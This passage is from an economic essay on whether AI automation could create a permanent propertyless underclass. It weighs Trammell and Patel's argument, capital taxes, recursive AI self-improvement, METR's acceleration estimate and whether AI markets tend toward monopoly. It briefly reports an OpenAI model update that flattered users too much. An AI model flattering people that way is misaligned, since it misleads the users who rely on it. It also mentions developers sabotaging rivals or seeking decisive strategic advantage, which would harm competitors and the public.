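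Trammell and Patel calculate a Gini coefficient of 0.9 for shareholdings, assuming that everyone within each wealth group owns the same amount. This figure is a minimum, since differences within the groups can only raise it, though they hesitate to call it one. The economist Paul Krugman warns in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026) that neither workers nor capitalists form a homogeneous class. A retired couple with a small pension fund and a billionaire with a stake in a private AI company both own capital, but only the billionaire is likely to pull far ahead.

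### How the gap would widen

Even at this level, inequality would stop growing if everyone paid the same tax rate, avoided sudden losses, saved the same share of their income and earned the same return. Trammell and Patel expect saving rates and returns to differ.

If nearly all income came from capital, anyone who persistently saved more than others would eventually have one of the largest incomes, whatever their reason for saving. So although rich people have tended to save more than poor people, the argument doesn't depend on their continuing to do so.

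Large investors can earn higher returns than small ones because some investments have fixed costs. Between 1980 and 2010, the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns, which Piketty attributed to their ability to hire better managers and invest in more kinds of assets. New companies also tend to grow fastest while they are private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Trammell and Patel think this share will keep rising because more of a company's value lies in technology that outsiders cannot easily assess. Extreme inequality would reinforce the trend, since companies have little reason to sell shares to the public when the public has almost no money.

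People can currently become rich by founding companies or joining them early. If AI systems founded the companies, the new fortunes would go to whoever owned those systems.

Small differences in returns lead to very large differences in wealth over a century. Suppose two families each start with $100,000, pay no tax and reinvest everything, and a third family has no capital.

| Growth | Start | After 50 years | After 100 years |
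|---|---|---|---|
| 7% a year | $100,000 | $2.95 million | $86.8 million |
| 5% a year | $100,000 | $1.15 million | $13.2 million |
| No capital | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The fortune growing at 7 percent is about 2.6 times the size of the one growing at 5 percent after 50 years and 6.6 times after 100. By then the family earning 5 percent is far behind, but it has more than 130 times what it started with. Only the family with nothing is in a permanent underclass, and a higher rate of return would not help it. If someone gave that family $1,000 and it earned 7 percent, it would need about 244 years to catch up with the family that started with $100,000 and earned 5 percent. The calculation assumes that nobody spends any of the money, so the family would need other income to live on.

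AI could also narrow these differences by making private companies easier to value, or by making it cheaper to pool many small savings into one large fund. Trammell and Patel accept this but doubt that the gap in returns will disappear, and they think it even less likely that the poor will ever earn more on their capital than the rich do.

### Ownership without a dominant developer

Inequality between owners and others does not require one company to dominate AI. Suppose a thousand AI companies compete and the richest 1 percent of people hold nearly all the shares in each of them. Incomes would be extremely unequal even though no company had any power over prices. Suppose instead that a single company sells all the world's AI and every adult has an equal share that they cannot sell. The company could set its own prices, but every adult would receive the same amount of its profits.

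Owners could pull ahead without being AI developers. Trammell and Patel point out that most of the profits from past inventions went to people who owned something that the invention made more valuable. Railways, for example, benefited people who bought and sold goods more than the owners of the lines. If competition forced AI companies to sell at cost, the owners of chip factories, power stations and robots could still grow much richer than people who owned nothing.

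The Australian economist and politician Andrew Leigh separates the two problems in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (2026). He argues that automation raises the return on wealth in general, while concentrated ownership of the leading models could let a few providers charge tolls across the economy. Competition between developers could lower those tolls, but it would help households that own no shares in the developers only by making what they buy cheaper.

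### What could break up a fortune

Fortunes have rarely lasted for centuries, partly because families divide them. Division matters less the faster the money grows after the family's spending. At 7 percent a year, a fortune multiplies by 7.6 in 30 years, so a parent with three children could leave each of them two and a half times what the parent inherited. At 1 percent, it multiplies by only 1.35, and each child gets less than half. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates under full automation to be many times higher than 5 percent, so dividing estates would shrink fortunes less than it does now. Dividing estates would give outsiders a share only when heirs married them or left them money.

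Heirs can also waste their inheritance. Trammell and Patel agree that this has limited family fortunes in the past, and they think it would be the only limit left in an automated world. But a family that spent its capital could not earn it back, so mobility would only be downward. Owners would know this and try to restrain their descendants, perhaps with trusts that pay out slowly.

Bad investments would have much the same result. Some owners would lose everything, and others would end up with what remained. Trammell and Patel argue that over a very long period, the largest share would go to people who take enough risk to grow quickly but not so much that a run of losses ruins them. They advise anyone who isn't already rich to take unusually large risks, though they admit that most who do will go bust.

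Owners might also lose their property to other owners. The LessWrong post *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain at the end of the French revolution?* describes a hypothetical in which some nobles make the law and the kingdom's finances so complicated that they can strip the others of their wealth through due process. A small shareholder would face the same danger if their company's managers and lawyers were all AI systems working for someone else. This danger makes many owners less secure without improving anyone else's position.

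Philanthropy could do more for people without capital. Laine calculates that if American billionaires gave 1 percent of their wealth to foreigners, their wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold for the gift to provide everyone on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000. That is about 16 doublings, and he notes that some forecasts have the economy doubling every few months. A commenter on his essay doubts that the rich will be so generous, because their concern for distant strangers depends on cultural forces that nobody predicts well. As with public support, a gift would take people out of the underclass only if they could invest it.

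None of these forces reliably turns new people into owners, unless the rich choose to give away assets. Spreading share ownership while people still earn wages would do so directly. Noema's *Extreme Inequality Presages The Revolt Against It* says the test for capitalism is whether it can turn more people into owners of growth. People who bought shares early could keep up with other owners as long as they saved at a similar rate. But the people most at risk earn too little to invest, so a savings campaign would not help them unless someone else supplied their first shares.

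### Thompson's and Mowshowitz's objections

Technology analyst Ben Thompson replied to Trammell and Patel in *AI and the Human Condition* (Stratechery, January 2026). He argues that if AI can do every job, everyone can have everything they want, and it may not matter who owns the robots. He also doubts that AI this powerful would remain under human control, or that property law as understood in 2025 would survive such abundance. Like Imas, he expects new kinds of work to appear, because people will always want things from other people.

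His point about abundance assumes that everyone would share in it. The owners of robots that could make food and clothes for everyone would not necessarily supply people who could not pay. A very rich society could support everyone at little cost, so hunger is unlikely if anyone with power cares to prevent it. But people living on that support would still depend on whoever provided it.

Trammell and Patel added several notes to their essay in the second week of January. They do not name Thompson, but two of the notes are relevant to his point about work. They define full automation as the point at which labour is no longer necessary for making what people value, even if people still work and perhaps earn very high wages. Machines need only be able to produce a reasonably close alternative to everything humans sell. This definition protects their forecast about inequality but weakens the case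 for an underclass, because people with very high wages could buy shares. Premise 3 would then be false for them, however far ahead the richest owners were.

Thompson also thinks the authors' real worry is envy. He argues that if people are still human enough to resent someone else's galaxy, they will also value each other's company and pay for it. In *Dos Capital* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports Patel's reply that his concern was indeed inequality itself, and that it would be hard to justify the heirs of Google's co-founder Larry Page owning galaxies even if everyone else had an income of $10 million a year. Mowshowitz would happily accept that arrangement. He sees nothing wrong with one person having a nice apartment while another has the Andromeda galaxy, but he accepts that people have good reason to fear great wealth because it turns into power.

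He mainly objects to Trammell and Patel's assumptions. He agrees that their conclusion follows if humans keep control of AI, remain the main owners of capital, and can enforce their property rights on any scale, but he doubts all three conditions. The highest returns would go to AI systems told to seek them, so if the law allowed AI systems to own property, they would eventually own nearly everything.

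Trammell and Patel assume instead that AI systems will themselves be property, which families can pass down like a factory. Mowshowitz is right that much of the argument depends on this assumption. If it is wrong, though, people without capital are no better off, and today's owners eventually end up without capital too.

### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel propose a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates on larger fortunes. They argue that taxing only land and other natural resources would not be enough, because these account for about 5 percent of the world's income. They would tax large inheritances most heavily and add public money to small ones, perhaps giving every child something at birth. People generally care less about money they will leave behind than about money they will spend, and about half of what they leave is simply what they had not used when they died. Taxing inheritances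 should therefore reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would. Mowshowitz replies that the owners in such a future might not die.

The tax would have to be worldwide because robot factories could be built anywhere. If one of two countries raised its tax, investors could put all their new money into the other. At a return of 5 percent a year, the low-tax country would take most of a decade to have twice as much capital as the other, but at 100 percent it would take less than a year. Laine is pessimistic about reducing inequality deliberately. He relies on *The Great Leveler*, the historian Walter Scheidel's study of inequality, which attributes the large reductions of the past to total war, revolution, state collapse and plague.

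Albrecht objects that even a worldwide tax would hurt workers for as long as their work still mattered. Savers stop adding capital when the return is too low, so a tax shrinks the stock of capital until it is scarce enough to earn savers the after-tax return they want. Workers then have fewer machines to help them, and their wages fall. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more the stock of capital shrinks.

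The previous section's formula, with an elasticity of 2, illustrates how large the loss could be. Suppose savers need a return of 15 percent a year to compensate them for waiting and for the obsolescence of their machines. Without a tax, they accumulate about 33 units of capital, and the wage is 1.71. A 25 percent tax on income from capital raises the pre-tax return they need to 20 percent. Capital eventually falls to about 6 units and the wage to 1.00. The tax raises 0.31 per worker, so even if the government gave workers all of it, they would have 1.31, less than the 1.71 they earned without the tax.

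The result depends heavily on the return savers require. If they needed only 8 percent after tax, the same tax would raise the pre-tax return they need to 10.7 percent, still below the 11 percent that capital always earns in this example. People would keep accumulating capital and wages would keep rising, though more slowly. If human work had already lost its value, there would be no wages for the tax to reduce. Albrecht's objection is therefore a strong reason not to introduce a heavy capital tax too early, but a much weaker reason to reject one under full automation. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth even then, but think it is still worthwhile for anyone who wants to limit inequality.

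The economist Tom Holden suggested taxing consumption instead, arguing that inequality in what people consume matters more than inequality in what they own. Trammell and Patel agreed in one of their January notes that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back to everyone in equal amounts, would not discourage saving in a fully automated economy. But they cautioned that it would still allow ownership, and whatever power comes with it, to concentrate.

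Preventing an underclass would require less equality than Trammell and Patel want. If everyone held an equal share of a tenth of all capital, and nearly all income came from capital, everyone would receive at least a tenth of the average income. In an economy ten times as rich as today's, that would be today's average. The gap between the richest owners and everyone else could still grow, but nobody would be without capital unless they sold their share. Trammell and Patel also worry that people might spend what they and their heirs will have to live on, and suggest that a government might have to limit how much anyone can spend.

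## Why one developer was expected to pull ahead of all others

Under the first four premises, a shareholder in almost any AI company, chip maker or power station could do well, but premise 5 leaves one developer with most of the gains. Its supporters usually start by noting that building AI consists largely of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and that AI can do more and more of this. The company with the best AI could then improve it faster than its rivals improved theirs, so even a small lead would grow.

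### From Good to Aschenbrenner

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the process in the mid-1960s. He imagined a machine better than any person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts thought that automating AI research could lead to such an explosion.

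Good's argument doesn't imply that one company would own the machines. If several laboratories automated their research at about the same time, they would all speed up together.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog in 2008 whether one AI project would pull ahead of all others. Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff, in which one project's AI would learn to improve its own design and become overwhelmingly powerful before anyone could copy it. Hanson expected growth to spread across the economy. Farming and industry had each made the world economy grow many times faster without leaving one tribe or town in charge, because others could copy the pioneers or trade with them. Hanson also thought a capable mind would need a huge stock of separate tools and knowledge, which no project could build alone. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might be enough.

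Yudkowsky and Hanson each got something right about modern AI. One fairly simple method, training large neural networks on large amounts of data, has produced a very wide range of abilities, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But several companies can buy the chips, data and staff the method needs, and several have reached similar abilities within months of one another, as Hanson's view would suggest.

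In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for "complete world domination". He thought whether one project gained such a lead would depend on how long the takeoff lasted compared with the gap between projects. The leader would probably finish before anyone else had started if the takeoff lasted days or weeks, but several projects would probably go through it together if it lasted decades. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even gradual progress could produce a decisive advantage.

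Aschenbrenner applied these ideas to existing companies and governments in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He argued that once AI could do an AI researcher's job, a laboratory could run millions of copies and fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He was mainly concerned with the contest between the United States and China, though people often cite the essays in support of a single corporate winner. He expected the American government to take charge of the work before the end of the decade, and he thought the laboratories' security was so poor that China could steal their secrets.

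### Promises to share the winnings

If one company might end up with a large part of the world's income, it makes sense to decide what happens to the money before anyone knows which company it will be. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under its nonprofit parent and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed a more general promise, the Windfall Clause, in 2020. AI developers would bind themselves in advance to give away part of any profits above some fraction of world output. World output is around $100 trillion a year, so a threshold of 1 percent would mean $1 trillion in annual profit, far more than any company has made. Signing would cost a company almost nothing at the time, which was meant to make the promise easier to accept.

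No leading developer is known to have adopted the clause, and OpenAI has abandoned its caps. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but didn't suit a world with many strong AI companies. OpenAI completed its move to ordinary shares that October, leaving the nonprofit with about 26 percent. The nonprofit gains if OpenAI does moderately well, because it now shares in profits that would never have reached the caps, but it loses if OpenAI becomes the monopolist the caps were designed for.

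Altman's reason fits the facts, although it also suited a company that wanted to raise a great deal of money. The Windfall Clause has a related weakness. If the threshold were 1 percent of world output and ten developers each earned 0.9 percent, they would earn 9 percent together and owe nothing.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose a follower's capability always trails the leader's by six months. The leader's advantage is then the progress it makes in six months. If capability doubles every d months, the leader is 2^(6/d) times as capable as the follower.

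| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

This is why a lead that hardly matters today could become enormous if AI accelerated its own development. The calculation assumes that the leader neither slows nor helps the follower. The delay would lengthen if the leader bought up the chips the follower needed, and shorten if the follower could learn from the leader's published work or use its products. The calculation also assumes that capability can be measured on a scale where doubling is meaningful, such as the amount of computing an older method would need to match the result. A model 64 times as capable on that scale might not be 64 times as useful.

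The advantage also lasts only while progress stays fast. If capability went from doubling every month to doubling every year, the gap would shrink from 64 times to 1.4 times within six months. If progress stopped, the follower would catch up.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, puts these ideas into a story. Its fictional American company, OpenBrain, starts with a lead of three to nine months. In early 2026, OpenBrain uses AI to improve its algorithms 50 percent faster than it could without AI. A later model triples the normal pace, and by the middle of 2027 the pace is about ten times normal. At that speed, a three-month lead is equivalent to two and a half years of ordinary progress in algorithms, and a nine-month lead to seven and a half years.

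Yet the research loop alone doesn't give OpenBrain control. Chinese spies steal one of its best models, and China's main developer ends up only about two months behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain becomes the only serious American developer because the president forces its domestic rivals to sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent.

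### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, models a leading and a following economy to study what could make an early lead last. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening the gap and the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter, unless there is a large outside shock.

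The model tracks the gaps between the two economies in AI quality, deployment, hardware for running AI and, in some versions, ordinary capital. Better AI encourages deployment, and deployment provides experience that improves AI. Both raise income, which pays for the hardware needed for further deployment. Hardware shortages and diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to others, work against the leader.

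Let x be the gap in AI quality and z the gap in deployment, both in logarithms. When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, they change according to

dx/dt = −mx + bz

dz/dt = cx − nz

The rates at which the two gaps would close on their own are m and n, b is how much deployment improves AI, and c is how much better AI increases deployment. Suppose m and n are both 0.2, so that either gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. If b and c are both 0.1, the gaps close. If b and c are both 0.3, the gaps grow without limit because bc (0.09) is greater than mn (0.04), even though the leader's technology keeps spreading to the follower. An intelligence explosion corresponds to a negative m, so a lead in quality widens by itself.

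Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations, giving the leader a head start of between three months and two years. Conditions favoured convergence in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start made this 100-fold gap more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed. In this model, the feedback matters more than the size of the initial lead.

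Extreme gaps were frequent mostly because of the ranges Sytsma chose. The self-reinforcing effect of AI quality (−m in the equations above) varied evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so an intelligence explosion was built into about 62 percent of the runs from the start. Those runs accounted for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs reached a gap that large, nearly all because income paid for more hardware.

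The figure of 0.50 also depends on an assumption about diffusion. Sytsma starts with an estimate that automation would make software progress about four times as fast, then assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI in the economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after others have imitated it. But the dispute is about how much the leader can keep. The simulations show how dominance could arise, but they can't be used to estimate how likely it is.

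Sytsma also let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich, by restricting the leader's access to hardware and slowing its deployment. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of cases with one.

This reasoning about economies may not carry over to companies. An economy can reinvest its whole national income, while a developer can reinvest only what it earns or raises from investors. Rival developers in the same country can buy from the same chip makers, hire one another's staff and use one another's products. Sytsma assumes competitive markets and perfect substitution between AI and human labour. He leaves out trade between the two economies and doesn't model how income is divided within either, so his leading economy could contain a single monopolist or a hundred competing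 AI companies. He adds that a decisive economic advantage need not be permanent, whereas premise 5 is about gains that one developer keeps.

### How far AI now speeds up AI research

In 2025 there was little hard evidence of any speed-up. In a randomised trial that year by the evaluation group METR, experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster.

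The tools have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In one recurring test, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

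AI agents are still weak at choosing what to work on. In another experiment, agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap in an open safety research problem, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

The best evidence on the overall effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the main benchmark estimate at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent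 confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Doubling the overall pace requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress in AI comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power for training. Since the growth of training compute had not sped up, better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,

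pace of discovery = √(research work × experiment compute)

With the same compute, researchers would therefore have to do four times as much work to double the pace and nine times as much to triple it. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra suggests the current figure may be around ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate it at about 12. The 2025 trial is a reason to be wary of such self-reports, but METR's main estimate is based on how well the models perform rather than on them.

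Readers cannot fully check that estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. If that is right, Anthropic's lead comes partly from knowledge that rivals could use as soon as they got it.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) places METR's result several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. METR does not report that AI has reached recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build their own successors. According to Bot Mutiny, AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw signs that it might soon.

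The evidence doesn't show whether any of this has widened a company's lead. If Anthropic advanced at 1.9 times the old pace for a year while a rival stayed at the old pace, its lead would grow by about 11 months of old-pace progress. If the rival sped up equally, the lead would stay the same. METR examined only Anthropic. Its estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models, so the drop doesn't prove that other developers are accelerating less.

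Comparisons of released models also cannot show whether one developer is pulling ahead, because developers keep some of their best models for internal use. A leader could be widening its lead while the public rankings stay close. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's acceleration is much easier to see once its unreleased models are included. So far, there is good evidence that the feedback Good described has begun, but none that only one developer benefits from it.

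### What could keep rivals close

Under Cotra's formula, a rival with four times as much computing power for experiments could keep up with a leader whose researchers got four times as much done. Automation also makes research labour plentiful, so computing power becomes the scarcer resource, and money can buy it. Anthropic accepts that chips, electricity or people's ability to review AI's work could limit progress. But Ben Lorica, in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

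Employees also take knowledge with them when they move to a competitor. Amodei and several colleagues worked at OpenAI before they founded Anthropic in 2021, and California, where both companies are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A departing researcher can't legally take documents but will remember which approaches worked. This could change if AI systems did most of the research, because fewer people would understand the latest methods and the systems would stay with the developer.

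A leading developer's models could be stolen, though, because a trained model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted the files online. Companies guard their best models much more closely than that. A thief would also need a great many chips to use a stolen model for research, and would fall behind again unless it stole the next model or built its own.

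Governments can either protect a leading developer's advantage or reduce it. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which slows some of the developers trying to catch up with American ones. But in a 1956 antitrust settlement, it required AT&T, the dominant telephone company, to license its existing patents to other American firms free of charge. A government that feared an AI developer would gain a decisive strategic advantage would have a much stronger motive to intervene, and might take over the developer. The public might not benefit, but the developer's shareholders would no longer control the gains.

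### From a better model to lasting control

If one developer got past all of these obstacles and became 64 times as capable as its nearest rival, its income would not necessarily be 64 times as large. Once the rival's model can keep a shop's accounts correctly, the shop's owner has little reason to pay much more for a model that can also design a reactor. The leader can charge a high price only for work that no other model can do well enough. With a constant six-month lead, it could charge that price for each new kind of work for six months.

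This is a serious problem for premise 5, because the underclass argument also assumes that machines will eventually do nearly all paid work. If the leader's AI reached that point in January, the follower's would reach it in July. The leader might still offer better quality or lower costs, or invent products that the follower couldn't yet make. But after July it would no longer be the only company able to replace human workers. The lead alone would not sustain a first-mover monopoly, meaning lasting control of a market by the firm that first reached a capability.

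The leader also has to decide whether to sell its best model. Sales bring in money for chips, but the buyers may include rivals, who can use the model in their own research. Keeping it private protects the lead but gives up the income. Simon Willison (2026) quoted a comment on his weblog proposing that the laboratory with the top model agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. The writer worried that a leader who reserves its best model for itself widens the imbalance of power. However, a company that had spent billions of dollars on the best model would have little reason to agree.

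To make its advantage last, the leader would have to use its months ahead to gain something that rivals couldn't copy later. Physical assets are the obvious choice, but Sytsma uses estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years to build a data centre. Very capable AI and robots might shorten those times, and a leader with enough money could buy existing plants instead, if the owners and regulators let it. Otherwise it would need a faster method, such as sabotaging its competitors' computers or gaining influence over a government. Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage covers such methods, but a company that used them would be relying on force or political power to keep its customers, and its opponents would include states as well as other AI developers.

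## Whether the market for AI models tends toward monopoly

Costs could also produce a monopoly. If one developer could serve every customer much more cheaply than several could, its rivals might lose money until they left the market, even if their models were almost as good. Water pipes and railway lines have costs like this, and some economists and lawyers think AI models do too.

### What a natural monopoly is

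A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than several firms could. Let C(Q) be what one firm spends to produce the quantity Q. With two firms, the condition is that however they divide the production,

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. A second factory would be a waste, and competition between the two would push prices so low that neither could recover its construction costs.

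AI models also cost a lot to create and little to use. Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, describe a market in which a developer spends $1 billion training a model and $5 billion running it, and takes in more than $10 billion. If one company served all the customers, it would spend $6 billion. Two companies that each trained a model and served half the customers would spend $7 billion between them, and four would spend $9 billion. If the models are interchangeable, the market is a natural monopoly by the strict definition.

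Despite their title, Goldstein and Salib mostly argue about whether the cost of training keeps rivals out. On these figures it does not. Customers pay at least $4 billion more than the market leader spends, so a rival that won a sizable share of the business could easily afford its own model. Whether rivals can enter matters more for premise 5 than the strict definition does, because a market can have several sellers even if some money is wasted on duplicate models.

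They also point out that once a factory is full, a second firm may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the first firm could. This applies much less to AI than to ping-pong balls. An AI developer that needs more capacity can copy its model to another data centre without training it again, while a new competitor has to pay for training first.

### Why AI might have one winner

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), two law professors, see several barriers to entry. Training takes a lot of computing power. Developers also have to clean and label their data, and owners of material that was once free, such as Reddit posts, have started to charge for it. The first product on the market gains users early, and their questions and reactions provide training data that no competitor has. That data improves the product, which attracts more users. Narechania and Sitaraman expect that in many fields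 only one or a few general models will survive for each type of application.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, add that the cost of entry keeps rising. Spending on computing power for leading models had grown about threefold a year over 15 years. The computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost about $130 million. If spending kept growing at the same rate, the computing power for a leading model would cost about $350 billion in 2030.

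Suppose customers pay developers a total of M a year above the cost of running the models, and each developer has to spend F a year developing new ones. The market can then support M/F developers. If there is room for six today, and F triples every year while M doubles, there will be room for four next year and only one after four years. If M grows faster than F, there will be room for more developers. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear which will grow faster.

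They also compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many companies competed fiercely and lost money for years before one or a few survived and raised their profits. In 2024, observers thought the leading AI developers charged barely enough to cover the cost of running their models. Low prices are therefore weaker evidence against a future monopoly than they seem, because a market can look competitive just before most competitors run out of money.

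### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Goldstein and Salib's main answer is fast following, in which a developer matches a leading model some months later, usually at lower cost. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million training V3, which was considerably better. V3 appeared in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4, although Goldstein and Salib write in one place that the gap was one year. DeepSeek's figure excludes the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this but reply that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did for about $5 million.

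Extra computing power brings diminishing returns, which makes it easier for other developers to follow the leader. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error is roughly inversely proportional to computing power raised to the power of 0.05. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have an error only about 12 percent higher, while halving the error would take about a million times as much computing power. This helps a cheap model get close to an expensive one, but a small difference in prediction error can mean a large difference in the work a model can do.

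Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data gives the leader much of an advantage. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning. They give a model difficult problems with answers that a computer can check, let it make many attempts, and strengthen whatever led to the right answers. This requires well-designed practice environments, which engineers can build without user data. User data can even make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much after training that relied too heavily on their approval.

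Korinek and Vipra largely agree about user data. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a trailing company can gain more from new data than the leader does if the benefit of extra data shrinks quickly enough. Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, adds that data counts as a serious barrier only if it keeps rivals out for a long time, not merely because it is expensive.

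However, practice environments also cost money, and a developer pays for them once however many customers it has. So reinforcement learning weakens the argument about user data but not the one about high fixed costs. User data may also become important again. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that developers who keep their models private could gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from users. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a model that learns an electrician's job by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands.

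Customers also have different tastes. Someone may prefer Claude for writing code and ChatGPT for mathematics, and pay for both. Goldstein and Salib think this makes monopoly even less likely. It probably does, although one company could sell several models with different strengths.

### Why some market power might be useful

Even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib would advise governments not to intervene for now. They rely on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. Companies innovate most when they have enough competition to push them but can still profit from what they invent. Patents let inventors profit by giving them a temporary monopoly. Similarly, a leading AI developer can charge a high price for a few months, until competitors catch up and it has to invent something better.

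If this is right, the leader's rent is temporary, but premise 5 requires a lasting one. However, a company that won every round would collect one temporary rent after another, and its shareholders might do as well as they would from a lasting rent. The argument therefore defeats premise 5 only if different companies win or the rents are small. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which the rents are tiny. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only 1 percent as profit, so together they earn $400 billion in a world economy of $672 trillion.

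### How much a follower saves by waiting

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the amount needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Other estimates are much higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the least computing power used so far to match each level of performance that an earlier model had reached. Its main estimate is a 60-fold improvement a year, and the median across levels is about 16-fold.

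Suppose the leader spends $1 billion on computing power to train a model. If the price of computing power stays the same, a follower would need to spend:

| Follower's delay | 2.8-fold a year | 16-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $771 million | $500 million | $359 million |
| 6 months | $595 million | $250 million | $129 million |
| 12 months | $354 million | $63 million | $17 million |
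| 24 months | $125 million | $4 million | $0.3 million |

Goldstein and Salib write that training an equally good model six months later is cheap. Yet they cite the eight-month estimate, under which waiting six months saves only about 40 percent. Their claim holds only if one of the faster rates is right or followers have some other way to save money.

In practice, followers seem to save much more computing power than the eight-month estimate implies. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Epoch AI scores the two models at 148 and 150 on its index of general capability, a difference well within the margin of error. It estimates that Moonshot used about one-eleventh as much computing power for training, though it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Under the eight-month estimate, Moonshot would have needed about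 three-fifths as much as OpenAI used for GPT-5.

Small developers may benefit less from better methods than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more as a developer uses more computing power. The first was the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the second was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency in a tiny experiment but multiplies it a thousandfold in a very large training run. Such a method would help a well-funded follower almost as much as the leader, but would help a university laboratory far less.

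### What followers need from the leaders

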